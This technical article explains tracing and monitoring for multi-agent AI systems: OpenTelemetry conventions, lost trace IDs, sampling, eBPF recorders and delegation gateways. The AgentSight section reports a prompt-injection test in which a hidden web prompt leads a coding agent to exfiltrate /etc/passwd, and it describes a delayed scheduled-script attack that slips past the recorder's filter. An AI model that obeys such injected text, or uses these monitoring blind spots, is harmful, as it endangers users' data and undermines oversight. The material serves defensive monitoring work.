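# Observability and Monitoring Infrastructure for Multi-Agent AI Systems

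## What has to be recorded when several AI agents share a task

A software system is observable if people can work out what it is doing, and why, from the data it emits while it runs. Engineers developed observability practices for web services, where a request passes through a series of programs that follow steps written in advance. Companies now give some of that work to groups of AI agents, which choose their own steps, so the records that suited web services cover only part of what people need to know about an agent's work.

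An agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, which are functions that do things like search the web, read a database or move money. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), an engineering account of a web research product, defines an agent in nearly the same way, as a model that uses tools on its own in a loop. A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that pass work or messages to one another. Usually one agent, the coordinator, delegates parts of the task to the others. Vendors also call it the lead agent, orchestrator or root agent. In Anthropic's product, the coordinator reads the user's question, plans the research and starts several other agents, which search in parallel and send back what they find.

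A run is one execution of a task from start to finish. Anthropic's engineers note that agents behave differently from run to run even with identical prompts, so a developer who repeats a failed task may well not see the failure again. In that case, the developer has only the record of the original run as evidence of what went wrong.

### Logs, metrics, spans and traces

The standard terms come from the *Observability primer* by OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose formats many monitoring products share. A log is a timestamped message that a program writes when something happens. A metric is a number aggregated over a period, such as the share of requests that failed in the last hour. A span records one timed operation, and a trace links the spans that belong to a single request. An agent's trace covers one run, and most of its spans are model calls and tool calls. Instrumentation is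 the code in the agent program or its framework that records all this.

Links between records matter because a log line such as "refund issued: 480" doesn't show which customer asked for what, or which agent chose the amount. A trace records the same event under the agent that caused it, alongside the steps that came before.

People use these records for monitoring and debugging. From here on, monitoring means noticing trouble and debugging means finding its cause. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter on how the company runs its large services, similarly separates what is broken from why. Metrics suit monitoring because a computer can calculate them over thousands of runs with little computation and sound an alarm when one crosses a threshold. Debugging usually starts from a single bad run and requires the trace of that run. Users did the monitoring for Anthropic's research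 product when they complained that its agents missed obvious information. The engineers could not tell whether the cause was poor search queries, poor sources or failing tools until they added tracing to the live system.

*Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of catching and repairing agents' mistakes in small workflows, such as order processing, by planting a wrong decision in 72 of 96 runs. When repair started only after the finished run had failed its final test, 99% of runs ended with the correct result, but only 50% avoided an unsafe action along the way, such as changing the wrong customer's order before correcting it. Using a detector to monitor and interrupt runs raised the share that avoided unsafe actions to 87.5%. Telling the repair step which earlier decision had caused the problem shortened repairs but rescued only two more runs, a difference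 that chance could explain. Most of the safety improvement in this experiment therefore came from early detection. The detector caught all 72 planted faults with no false alarms, which suggests that they were easier to spot than faults in a live system would be.

### A refund that goes wrong

Suppose a shop uses three agents to handle its returns. A customer sends back a $48 lamp from a $480 order.

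1. The coordinator looks up the returns policy.
2. It asks a records agent for the amount.
3. The records agent calls a tool, `lookup_order`, which returns both figures: 48 for the lamp and 480 for the order.
4. The records agent reports 480 to the coordinator.
5. The coordinator asks a payments agent to refund 480.
6. The payments agent calls `issue_refund(480)`, and the tool returns "success".
7. The coordinator tells the customer that the refund is done.

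The shop has overpaid by $432, but its operations staff would see little sign of it. Google recommends that a team able to track only four metrics choose latency (how long requests take), traffic, errors and saturation (how close the system is to capacity). A $480 refund takes as long as a $48 refund and uses the same capacity. Both tools responded without an error code, so monitoring shows no errors or downtime. A chart of the average refund might move a little, but one more $480 refund would not stand out in a shop where customers do return orders of that size.

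Engineers knew about this gap long before AI agents. Google counts a response with a success code but the wrong content as an error, and warns that only end-to-end tests will detect it. OpenTelemetry gives the example of an online shop that is up 100% of the time but fails to add the black shoes a customer selects to the cart. In conventional software, such an error usually comes from a bug that recurs under the same conditions, so a test can reproduce it. But an agent may pick the wrong figure in one run and the right one in the next.

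The closest published parallel to the lamp is another illustration from *Agent System Operations*, in which an agent processes an employee's expenses. The agent reads the receipt, wrongly classifies a sightseeing tour as a conference activity, checks the policy and submits the claim. Every span completes successfully, and the company pays for the tour.

Researchers call such failures silent, but they define the term slightly differently. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025) uses it for any departure from the intended behaviour that produces no clear error signal. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) is stricter and calls a failed run silent if its last step was correct, judged only on what the agent knew at the time. The refund meets both definitions. At step 7 the coordinator had no reason to doubt the refund, and at step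 6 the payments agent paid the amount the coordinator had requested. Step 4 was incorrect even by this standard, because the records agent had both figures.

### The message between the agents

Both tools worked correctly. `lookup_order` returned accurate data, and `issue_refund` paid the sum it received. The error occurred in step 4, when the records agent passed on the order total. One could also blame step 2, where the coordinator asked for "the amount" without saying which. Either way, the fault lies in a message from one agent to another. A record of the tool calls alone would show that `lookup_order` returned 48 and 480 and that `issue_refund` received 480, but not how the agents came to use 480.

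Current logging also covers messages least well. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 studies, found that logging methods widely capture individual model and tool calls but capture interactions between agents less consistently. It found similar gaps for the agents' reasoning and permissions. Besides what each agent did, the log must record which agents were dealing with each other and on whose behalf.

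For the lamp, a useful record would include the text, sender and receiver of the messages in steps 2, 4 and 5, the full result of `lookup_order` rather than just a status code, and the amount passed to `issue_refund`. It would also help to record which version of the returns policy the coordinator read and whether the payments agent had authority to refund more than the price of one item. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), an industry body for open agent software, adds a question that people easily forget, which is whether the agent that delegated the work checked what came back. Here it did not, and the only sign of this in the trace is that no step between 4 and 5 compares the figure with anything.

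*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of a single message from another agent. The researchers gave a receiving model a question and the evidence to answer it, and varied only whether it also saw another agent's answer. Messages often helped when the receiver would otherwise have been wrong. But of 2,667 questions that receivers could answer correctly alone, they got 297 (11.1%) wrong once they saw the message, and the rate reached 32% for the worst pairing of model and test. In 77 of 82 such cases that the researchers examined, the receiver had adopted the sender's specific wrong answer. Explicitly instructing the receiver to put the evidence first did not reduce the effect. The main model tested, gpt-4o-mini, is old, so the exact rates may not apply to current systems, although the pattern also appeared with the four other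 receivers. The coordinator in the refund case is in a weaker position than any of these receivers because it has no evidence of its own about the price of the lamp.

A second study, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), analysed the whole of 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In 72% of them the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The same thing happened in step 3 of the refund, where the 48 was available but no agent used it. The percentages are rough, because a language model annotated the traces, one at a time. If they are close to right, an outside reader with access to the full contents of a trace would often be able to find evidence of the error.

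The contents of agents' exchanges may not be available. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic monitors its agents' patterns of decision and interaction without monitoring the contents of individual conversations. AAIF likewise advises teams to store metadata first, to blank out sensitive tool arguments early, and to capture raw text only for sampled runs, failures or debugging. These precautions are sensible because the same fields may hold names, addresses and passwords, but they can also hide faults. The refund run has an ordinary pattern, so if the instrumentation blanks out the figures, the record will not show the fault.

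### Two kinds of check, and how to score them

A rule-based check is a fixed, explicit test that a program applies to a trace. A model-based monitor, called a model judge in evaluation studies, is a language model that reads the trace and judges it.

A rule that no refund may exceed the order total would miss the shop's error, because the refund and the total were both $480. A rule that compares the refund with the price of the returned item would catch it, provided that somebody thought of the rule beforehand and the trace records the item price in machine-readable form. That rule would also flag a legitimate refund of $53 that includes $5 for postage. Rules suit some faults very well. *Agent System Operations* describes an agent that cancels a patient's appointment before it has secured a new one, and a rule about the order of the two tool calls covers that fault completely. The sightseeing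 tour is harder to catch with a rule, because it is difficult to list in advance everything that does not count as a conference activity. A model that reads the receipt might well catch it, but it might also misread the receipt or give a different verdict on a second reading, and each reading costs money.

To compare checks one needs numbers. Take 100 runs, of which 10 contain a fault, and a check that produces these results:

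| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Sound runs | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Recall is the share of real faults that the check flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged runs that contain a fault, here 8 out of 17, or about 47%. The false-positive rate is the share of sound runs that the check wrongly flags, here 9 out of 90, or 10%. The overall share of correct verdicts is a poor guide because a check that never flags anything would judge 90 of the 100 runs correctly but have a recall of zero.

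Precision depends heavily on how common faults are. If the same check is run on 1,000 runs, 10 of them faulty, it still finds 8 faults, but it also flags 99 of the 990 sound runs, and precision drops to about 7%. A reviewer would open about 13 alarms for each real fault. Google has found that on-call staff who receive too many alerts begin to skim or ignore them, including the real ones, so low precision can eventually reduce recall as well. The table also depends on somebody knowing which runs were faulty. If the person who labels the runs overlooks an overpaid refund, that run counts as sound, and the check is scored as correct for not flagging it.

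### Complete traces and interpretable traces

A complete trace keeps everything needed to answer later questions about a run, while an interpretable trace is one that a person can read and understand in the time available. The two goals conflict once runs grow beyond a few steps. OpenAI's *Tracing* includes a small example in which three agents worked for 97 seconds and left 24 spans. Their models processed 252,468 tokens (fragments of words), of which the agents wrote only 2,699. The rest was input, and a trace that kept all of it verbatim would be as long as a thick book. Wang and colleagues dropped seven traces from their study of failed runs because each exceeded 200,000 characters, more than they thought any person or model could read in one pass. But shortening a trace is risky because nobody knows in advance which details a later question will depend on. "The coordinator confirmed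 the amount and issued the refund" is a fair summary of the lamp case, but it omits the figure 48. One can store everything and show people a short view, and AAIF recommends reading traces this way, from the run summary down to the one or two spans that look wrong. How well this works depends on whether the faulty step looks wrong in the short view, and in the refund run no step does until somebody reads the figures.

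## OpenTelemetry's standard for tracing agents

OpenTelemetry publishes semantic conventions, which are agreed names for spans and the fields inside them, so that monitoring products don't need a separate reader for each agent framework's format. A working group began a set for generative AI in April 2024, according to *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, a guide by the database company Greptime. The group started with single model calls and later covered agents, tools and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tools that run as separate programs.

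### How instrumentation builds a trace

When an operation starts, the instrumentation opens a span, gives it a span ID and records the start time. If another span is already open, the new span copies that span's trace ID and stores that span's ID as its parent ID. Otherwise, the instrumentation generates a new trace ID, and the span becomes the root of a new tree. The instrumentation also adds attributes (named values such as the tool or model in use) and records the end time when the operation finishes. The program sends finished spans in batches to a storage system, which rebuilds the tree from the parent IDs.

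In the refund run, the span for the payment might look like this, with short IDs in place of the long ones that real systems use:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Trace ID | t1 |
| Span ID | s12 |
| Parent ID | s10 |
| Start and end | 14:02:09.310 and 14:02:09.655 |
| Name | `execute_tool issue_refund` |
| Attributes | `gen_ai.operation.name` = `execute_tool`; `gen_ai.tool.name` = `issue_refund` |

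### The span types

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines the spans for agents, and its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines those for model and tool calls. Each span attribute has a requirement level, from "required" to "opt-in", and the instrumentation omits opt-in attributes unless the developer enables them.

| Span | What it times | Main attributes | Opt-in attributes |
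|---|---|---|---|
| `create_agent` | Setting up an agent | Agent name, ID and version; model | System instructions |
| `invoke_agent` | An agent's work on one request | Agent name and ID; conversation ID; token counts | Instructions; input and output messages; tool definitions |
| `execute_tool` | One tool call | Tool name and type; call ID | Arguments; result |
| Model call, usually `chat` | One request to a model | Provider; model requested; model that responded; token counts | Instructions; input and output messages; tool definitions |

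`create_agent` mainly suits services that host agents remotely. Version 1.41 of the conventions added another type, `invoke_workflow`, which Greptime describes as the execution of a predefined workflow, where the agent doesn't choose the steps. The two model names in the last row can differ because a developer may request `gpt-4o` and get a response from a dated version such as `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`. A change in the responding model's name is one of the first things to look for when an agent suddenly behaves differently.

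None of these span types represents a message from one agent to another. An `invoke_agent` span identifies the agent doing the work but has no attribute for the agent that requested it, so a reader has to infer the caller from the parent ID. The conventions also lack a type for a person's approval of a tool call. Cloudflare, which hosts web applications and agents, uses its own `tool_approval` span for this.

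### The refund as a span tree

If all three agents of the refund example run with instrumentation and the IDs pass between them correctly, the run produces 14 spans:

```
s1  invoke_agent coordinator
    ├── s2   chat
    ├── s3   execute_tool lookup_policy         step 1
    ├── s4   chat                               step 2: asks for "the amount"
    ├── s5   invoke_agent records
    │        ├── s6   chat
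    │        ├── s7   execute_tool lookup_order   step 3: returns 48 and 480
    │        └── s8   chat                        step 4: reports 480
    ├── s9   chat                               step 5: asks for a refund of 480
    ├── s10  invoke_agent payments
    │        ├── s11  chat
    │        ├── s12  execute_tool issue_refund   step 6: pays 480
    │        └── s13  chat
    └── s14  chat                               step 7: tells the customer
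```

The explanatory notes on the right would not appear in the trace. The messages in steps 2, 4 and 5 have no spans of their own because their text is part of the output of model calls s4, s8 and s9. Even without any text, the tree is of some use to someone who already knows the refund was wrong. The only tool call under s10 is `issue_refund`, so the payments agent never looked up the order and must have relied on the figure it received.

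### When the trace ID gets lost

Inside a single program, the instrumentation can find the open span in memory. When an agent calls another agent that runs as a separate program, the caller has to send the trace ID and its span ID with the request. The usual format is W3C Trace Context, a web standard that puts both IDs into a short text field named `traceparent`.

According to Anthropic's documentation, its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, starts the coding agent Claude Code as a separate process and passes it `traceparent` as an environment variable. Claude Code then attaches its spans to the developer's existing trace. Without `traceparent`, those spans would form what Anthropic calls a "disconnected root". Claude Code also passes the same value to the shell commands it runs. When an agent delegates to a subagent, the subagent's spans nest under the tool call that started it,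 so the whole delegation appears as one trace.

Suppose that the shop's payments agent runs as a separate service and the coordinator's request leaves out `traceparent`. The instrumentation at the other end finds no open span, generates a new trace ID and starts again from a root:

```
trace t1
s1  invoke_agent coordinator
    ├── s2 to s9, as before
    ├── s10  invoke_agent payments      (nothing beneath it)
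    └── s14  chat

trace t2
u1  invoke_agent payments
    ├── u2   chat
    ├── u3   execute_tool issue_refund
    └── u4   chat
```

In t2, an agent receives a request for a $480 refund and pays it, which looks fine. The lamp's price is in t1, under `lookup_order`. A rule that compares the refund with the item price needs one figure from each tree, but the IDs don't link the two trees. If the records agent also runs separately and loses the trace ID, the run splits into three trees.

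When a program doesn't pass on the trace context, the trace breaks without an error message. Cloudflare's AI Gateway, a service that relays requests to models, generates a new trace ID if a request arrives without one. Greptime describes the same break between agents and MCP servers, which produced two unconnected traces for a single tool call. Version 1.39 of OpenTelemetry's conventions covers that case, but it only works if the programs on both sides pass on the context.

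A conversation ID is a partial fallback. Honeycomb, an observability vendor, requires the attribute `gen_ai.conversation.id` on every span in a conversation and uses it to group the traces. This would group t1 and t2 if the coordinator sent the conversation ID to the payments service, but the parent link would still be missing. If the coordinator had called the payments agent twice, an investigator would have to guess from the timestamps which call led to which refund.

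A trace with the right IDs can still lack spans. Claude Code sends its traces every five seconds by default, and if the process is killed, any unsent spans are lost. According to Anthropic, if the storage system is unreachable, the agent keeps running normally and Claude Code drops the data, reporting an error only if the developer has turned on extra diagnostics. A missing span is therefore weak evidence that a step never happened.

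### What the trace leaves out by default

OpenTelemetry advises instrumentation developers not to capture instructions, inputs or outputs unless the user opts in. It cites privacy, the cost of storing so much text, regulatory requirements, and the need for separate access rules for operational data and user data.

OpenTelemetry's standard makes it opt-in to record the result of `lookup_order`, the arguments of `issue_refund` and the text of all three messages in the refund run. By default, the trace would hold 14 spans with names, times and token counts, but would not include the values 48 or 480.

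OpenTelemetry's guidance gives developers who do want the content two options. They can write it directly onto the spans, which suits test environments and systems with little traffic. Or they can store it elsewhere and put a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends this second option for live systems with a lot of data or sensitive data, because the company can then set separate access rules for the content. As of April 2026, the project had not documented a common way to write that reference, so a tool that can follow one product's references may be unable to follow another's.

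Agents produce so much content partly because each span repeats most of the one before. The input to a model call is the chat history so far, including earlier tool calls and their results. If an agent makes 50 model calls, starting with an input of 1,000 tokens and adding 1,000 each time, the last input contains 50,000 tokens, but the 50 inputs together contain 1,275,000. The repetition can help with debugging, since a single span may be enough to find a mistake. In the refund run, the input of s8 would include the full result of `lookup_order` and the output would contain the figure 480, so a reader could see the mistake without opening any other span.

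Developers cannot assume that their framework follows OpenTelemetry's default. Cloudflare's documentation, for example, describes different defaults for different ways of building an agent on its platform. With its Think framework, or with a wrapper for the popular AI SDK toolkit, the trace contains no messages, tool arguments or tool results unless the developer turns them on. With another framework, Flue, the trace contains all of these, plus system instructions and tool definitions, unless the developer turns them off. Of these defaults, only Flue's would let a shop find the wrong figure afterwards, but the shop might also be storing its customers' names and addresses without having decided to.

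Defaults also vary between products from the same company. Anthropic's Agent SDK leaves content out by default, while Anthropic's *Configure a custom OpenTelemetry collector* explains how to export a full audit trail from its Microsoft Office agents, including prompts and tool inputs and outputs. If one deployment of the Agent SDK serves many customers, each event records the identity of the service's own credential, so a developer who wants to know which customer an agent acted for has to add the customer's ID to each request.

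Even with content turned on, Cloudflare may cut long messages and tool results to fit its size limits, and it warns that traces are "not a complete or lossless record of a conversation". It keeps traces for only three days on its free plan and seven on its paid plan. If the shop's accountant doesn't notice the missing $432 until the end of the month, the trace will probably be gone.

### One record per model call

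Until version 1.37, the conventions used a separate event for each message in a conversation. Long conversations produced many small events, which Greptime says were painful to search and match up. Version 1.37 replaced them with three attributes that hold the system instructions, all the input messages and all the output messages of a model call. The instrumentation can put these on the span or in a single event that describes the whole call. Keeping everything in one place makes the record much larger, so it is more likely to exceed a storage system's limits and have its end cut off.

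Agents in the same system may write traces in different formats, some using the old one and some the new. OpenTelemetry told developers whose instrumentation used version 1.36 or earlier to keep the old format as the default and offer the new one through a setting, `gen_ai_latest_experimental`. Coralogix, another observability vendor, includes that setting in its instructions for tracing calls to Anthropic's models.

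Version 1.37 also renamed some fields, which can break rule-based checks. For example, the attribute for the model's provider changed from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`. A rule that selects spans by the old name would match nothing in a new trace, so it would raise no alarms even if there were faults. Teams can detect this problem by counting how many spans each rule examines.

### Sampling

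Companies with heavy traffic often keep only a sample of their traces. Suppose the shop handles a million runs and 1 in 10,000 fails silently, as the refund did, for a total of 100 failures. A random 1% sample keeps 10,000 runs, including one failure on average, and has a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of including none. If a customer complains about a particular refund, there is only a 1% chance that the shop still has the trace.

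Lost trace IDs make sampling more damaging. Normally the decision to keep or drop a trace travels with the trace ID, so all the agents in a run follow it. If the payments agent starts a new trace, its instrumentation makes a separate random choice, and the chance of keeping both halves of the run falls to 1% of 1%, or 1 in 10,000. The shop would then need about 100 million runs to expect to keep both halves of a single silent failure.

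Head sampling, the simplest method, decides at the start of a run whether to keep its trace, so it can use only the information available at that point. OpenTelemetry lists the attributes that instrumentation should supply early for this purpose. For a model call, they are the operation name, the provider, the requested model, and the server's address and port, none of which indicates how the run will end.

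Tail sampling decides whether to keep a run after it has finished. A typical policy keeps every run that contains an error, plus a random share of the rest. Under the conventions, an operation should get an error attribute only if it ends in an error. The refund run ended with a status of "success", so it still has a 1% chance of being kept. Keeping the slowest runs would not help either.

A shop could do better by selecting runs according to what is at stake. The conventions recommend recording the tool name on every tool span, so a tail-sampling policy could keep all runs that include `issue_refund` and discard most runs that only answer questions. If all 100 silent failures were wrong refunds, this policy would keep them all. The shop would still need to opt in to recording content to see the figures.

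The shop could also save the messages from every run, including runs whose spans the sampler discards. OpenTelemetry recommends that instrumentation with a function for uploading messages to external storage call it whether or not the sampler keeps the span. The shop would then have the messages of all million runs but the span trees of only 10,000. Discarding a span also discards its reference to the messages, so the upload function should save the trace ID with them to let people find the messages from a particular run.

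### Status and adoption

The conventions are widely used but unfinished. In April 2026, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* listed their status as "Development", meaning that names and structures could still change. OpenTelemetry has since replaced that page with a notice, *Moved*, which directs readers to a separate repository for the generative AI conventions. The move lets the group issue versions on its own schedule. Boyu Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dates the move to June 2026 and reports that the new repository still carried the "Development" label and had no official release as of 21 August. Business Tech Navigator, a secondary site, nonetheless presents the conventions as a new release.

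Vendors are adopting the conventions before a stable version exists. Cloudflare's agent spans follow them, so other tools that read OpenTelemetry data can use the spans. Greptime names Datadog as one of the first commercial platforms to support version 1.37 and later, but in May 2026 Greptime described the instrumentation for two popular agent frameworks, LangGraph and CrewAI, as still in progress. Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* provides its business agents' sessions in OpenTelemetry format.

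Anthropic added trace export to the Claude Platform, its service for developers, on 14 October 2026. The feature is in beta and covers both direct requests to Claude models and sessions of Managed Agents, which Anthropic hosts, according to the company's release note (reproduced in Releasebot's *Claude Developer Platform Updates & Release Notes*, 2026). Anthropic's software libraries for seven programming languages emit spans from the developer's own program, and the Claude API sends its own spans once the developer has entered a destination in the Claude Console.

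A product can export data in OpenTelemetry's format without following the agent conventions. Anthropic's Agent SDK, for example, uses its own span names, such as `claude_code.llm_request` and `claude_code.tool`. If the shop ran its payments agent on this SDK and its other two agents on a framework that follows the conventions, all the spans could arrive in the same storage system and even in the same trace. But a search for spans named `execute_tool` would return the calls to `lookup_policy` and `lookup_order` and miss the one that paid out the money.

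## AgentSight and recording from outside the agent program

Instrumentation inside an agent program records only activity that passes through the code it covers. If an agent runs a shell command, the trace may show only one successful `execute_tool` span, even if the command started other programs, changed files and contacted other computers. Boundary recording captures this activity from outside the agent program, at the operating system, the network or a gateway.

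*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the gap with a scripted test. An agent ran a script that wrote and renamed a file, and a monitoring script unrelated to the agent later read the file. The agent's own trace, recorded with the tracing product Langfuse, contained nothing about the second script, which had no instrumentation and received no trace ID. A recorder in the operating system linked the second script to the agent's file in all 120 runs. The researchers designed the test around this gap, so it doesn't show how often the gap occurs with real agents.

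*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls instrumentation inside agent frameworks brittle because developers must keep updating it as the frameworks' interfaces change. Even a well-maintained trace is the program's own record of what it did. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) points out that a shell command in a trace doesn't prove that the corresponding program ran.

### How AgentSight records a run

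AgentSight runs on Linux, and its probes are small programs loaded into the kernel using a technology called eBPF. The kernel is the core of the operating system. It starts programs and handles their access to files and the network. Before the kernel accepts an eBPF program, it checks that the program will finish and won't touch memory it shouldn't. It then runs the program whenever a chosen event occurs.

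1. **Read the model traffic.** Agents usually reach their models over encrypted connections, so a recorder on the network would capture only scrambled data. AgentSight places probes on `SSL_write` and `SSL_read`, the functions through which common encryption libraries send and receive data. The text is still readable when it enters `SSL_write` and is readable again when it leaves `SSL_read`.
2. **Record system events.** Other probes record when a process (a running program) starts another process, opens a file or connects to a network address.
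3. **Drop unrelated events.** A filter in the kernel keeps only events from the agent's process and its descendants, because a busy machine produces far too many events to store them all.
4. **Match words to actions.** A separate program links each model response to the system events that it seems to have caused.
5. **Judge the result.** A second language model reads the combined record in the role of a security analyst and returns a written assessment with a confidence score. This part of AgentSight is a model-based monitor.

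The matching in step 4 uses three signals. The first is descent, meaning whether the agent's process or one of its descendants performed the action. The second is timing, with a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the model's response. The third is content, such as a file name, web address or command that appears in both the response and the system event. For example, if a model writes `gcc main.c` and a child of the agent's process starts `gcc` with that argument 200 milliseconds later, all three signals match.

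The agent's developers don't have to change any code, but someone has to attach the probes to the right functions. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapt their later eBPF recorder, described in *AgentLoupe*, to different agent programs by finding the correct entry point to each program's encryption library. The probes read prompts and responses even if the developer hasn't opted in to recording content, so whoever runs the machine makes the privacy decision that OpenTelemetry leaves to the developer.

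### Test cases and overhead

Zheng and colleagues tried AgentSight on three cases. In one, they asked a coding agent to download and build a software project whose instructions pointed to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt made the agent read `/etc/passwd`, a file that lists a machine's user accounts, and send it to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events, from the page visit to the file transfer, and merged them into 37. The second model gave the run a high attack score because the agent's actions didn't fit its stated goal.

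In another case, a research agent kept calling a web search tool with the same incorrect arguments, and the tool returned an error each time. Given the record of these calls, the second model correctly identified a persistent tool error as the cause of the loop.

In the multi-agent case, AgentSight recorded six Claude Code subagents developing software together. After matching, the record contained 3,153 events. The user-interface agent and the testing agent sometimes delayed each other, partly because each needed files the other had locked, which led to many retries. An ordinary trace would probably show the retries as slow or repeated tool calls, and the file events help explain them. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a clearer division of roles would save time and tokens, but they didn't test this.

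These cases show what AgentSight can find, but give no recall or false-positive rate.

The researchers did measure how much AgentSight slowed an agent down, using Claude Code on three tasks. Bao and colleagues later repeated the measurement on similar tasks with a newer version of Claude Code:

| Task | Added time, original test (3 runs) | Added time, later test (5 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% |
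| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| Compiling a program | 0.4% | 1.7% |

The original average was 2.9%. With so few runs, the differences between the two tests may be noise, but the slowdown was below 5% in both. Zheng and colleagues mention the cost of the second model as a challenge but give no figure.

Recording from outside can be much slower without eBPF. Wong and Chen built a collector that also works on Windows and macOS. It takes snapshots of the running processes at intervals instead of reacting to each event. On three test workloads that created many files and processes, it added between 62% and 409% to the running time. It also missed short-lived processes. When a process lasted about 16 milliseconds, snapshots every 20 milliseconds caught it in 18 of 30 trials, and snapshots every half second never caught it.

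### Matching system events to an agent

The kernel tracks processes, and several agents can share one. In Wong and Chen's test with AutoGen, a real agent framework, their system linked three agents to the same process. If the shop's coordinator, records agent and payments agent also share a process, tracing process descent won't distinguish them.

Suppose `issue_refund` is a program that the payments agent starts with the amount as its argument. AgentSight would record the command `issue_refund 480`, which is good evidence that the agents' process sent 480, whatever their own trace contains. The timing would link the command to the model response just before it, in which the payments agent made the tool call. But 480 appears in three model responses: the records agent's report, the coordinator's request and the payments agent's tool call. The records agent's report, where the mistake occurred,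 would probably fall outside the half-second window because other model calls came in between.

An investigator would have to search the intercepted text for the model call that received both figures and returned only 480. If the request begins with instructions for a records agent, the investigator can infer that this agent chose the figure. The investigator may still not know why, since the response might be a single sentence giving the amount.

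Automatic matching can also attribute an action to the wrong agent, for example when two payments agents each issue a $480 refund at about the same moment. Wong and Chen's matching program links a command to a process only if exactly one recorded process fits. If two fit, it makes no link, even if one seems the better match. It labels each link as inferred, not as proof of cause. This rule avoids many wrong guesses, but it depends on a complete record. When Wong and Chen removed the true process from the record in a test and left one lookalike, the program linked the command to the lookalike. A collector that misses short-lived processes could cause the same error.

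Delayed actions are another problem for AgentSight. Bao and colleagues describe an attack in which an agent schedules a malicious script to run hourly. An hour later, the system's scheduler runs the script, which connects to the attacker. The scheduler is not a descendant of the agent's process, so AgentSight's filter would drop these events, and the hour's delay far exceeds AgentSight's timing window. Bao and colleagues infer this from AgentSight's design and didn't test AgentSight on the attack.

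Their own recorder, AgentLoupe, labels each exchange with a model and attaches the label to the part of the program that made the request. The label passes to any process that part starts and any file it writes, and then to any process that opens the file. In a test of the scheduled attack, the label linked the attacker's connection to the exchange in which the agent wrote the script. AgentLoupe added 4.5% to 8.0% to the running time of the three tasks above. Its developers haven't measured how often labels spread to unrelated activity or get lost. Both are risks, because a process may open a labelled file without using its contents, and Cui and colleagues' similar labels disappear when the computer restarts.

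### A gateway for delegated calls

Probes on one computer can't record what an action does inside a remote service. If the payments agent runs on another company's server, the shop's record shows a connection to that server but not what happened there.

Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, propose recording at a gateway between agents and their tools. They organise the records by delegation, an authorisation that a person or service gives to an agent. An agent can use a delegation over many steps and pass part of it to other agents. When a tool call arrives, the gateway issues or checks a delegation ID and ties it to an authenticated user. It then translates the tool's operation into a common verb, such as "read", "write", "share" or "invoke", and writes a record.

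For the refund, the record might contain:

| Field | Value | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Time and event ID | 14:02:09.310; e7 | Yes |
| Delegation ID | d2 | Yes |
| Parent delegation ID | d1, the coordinator's delegation | No |
| User who gave the authority | returns manager | Yes |
| Agent | payments | Yes |
| Tool | payment system | Yes |
| Tool's own operation | `issue_refund` | No |
| Common verb | invoke | Yes |
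| Outcome | success | No |
| Trace ID and span ID | t1; s12 | No |

The delegation ID shows whose authority the agent acted under, but the record doesn't list what that authority allowed. An investigator would have to look up the terms of d2 elsewhere to learn whether the payments agent was allowed to refund more than the price of one item. The gateway also doesn't record message contents or tool arguments, so neither 48 nor 480 would appear in the record. The faulty message from the records agent to the coordinator wouldn't pass through the gateway unless the shop had set up its agents to call one another as tools.

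The gateway would still help if a lost trace ID had split the run into separate traces. A search for d1 and its descendants would find both `lookup_order` and `issue_refund`, as long as the agents' delegations link back to d1. If a call arrived without a delegation, the gateway would mark it as "unbound" or "unknown", so the gap would be visible. But a delegation can last much longer than a run. If the manager gave the coordinator one standing authorisation for all returns, d1 would cover thousands of refunds. The shop would need a new delegation for each return to isolate this refund.

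Mishra and Sharad argue that systems must record delegations at the time of the action because investigators can't reliably reconstruct them later. Suppose an agent works under two delegations at once and leaves six events, spread over two traces and several tools. An investigator could assign the events to delegations by trace or by tool, and both assignments would fit the record equally well. Mishra and Sharad generalise the example with a formal proof that if nothing in the record depends on the delegation, many assignments will always produce the same record. This is true almost by definition, and the remedy is to add a field for the delegation. They accept that an OpenTelemetry span could carry a delegation ID, but stress that someone must also control who issues the IDs and how an agent's ID relates to those of the agents it delegates to.

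They measured how badly investigators would do without such IDs by simulating three kinds of work: parallel reads across several tools, work shared among several agents, and work with many retries. Each simulation had 3,000 runs. Each percentage in the table is the median share of a delegation's actions that a method recovered. The number after it is the median number of ways to group the actions that still fitted the record.

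| Method | Parallel reads | Several agents | Many retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group by trace | 6%; 1 | 100%; 1 | 4%; 1 |
| Group by time | 100%; 169 | 100%; 10,856 | 100%; 130 |
| Combine trace, time, user, agent and tool | 100%; 1,543 | 100%; 107,718 | 100%; 1,107 |
| Use the gateway's delegation ID | 100%; 1 | 100%; 1 | 100%; 1 |

Grouping by trace gave a single answer but missed most of the actions in two of the three simulations, because one delegation typically covered dozens of unconnected pieces of work. It did well in the simulation with several agents only because each delegation there happened to have one connected trace. The broader methods typically recovered every action but left many possible groupings. The study doesn't report how many unrelated actions they included, so their 100% recovery rate may overstate their accuracy.

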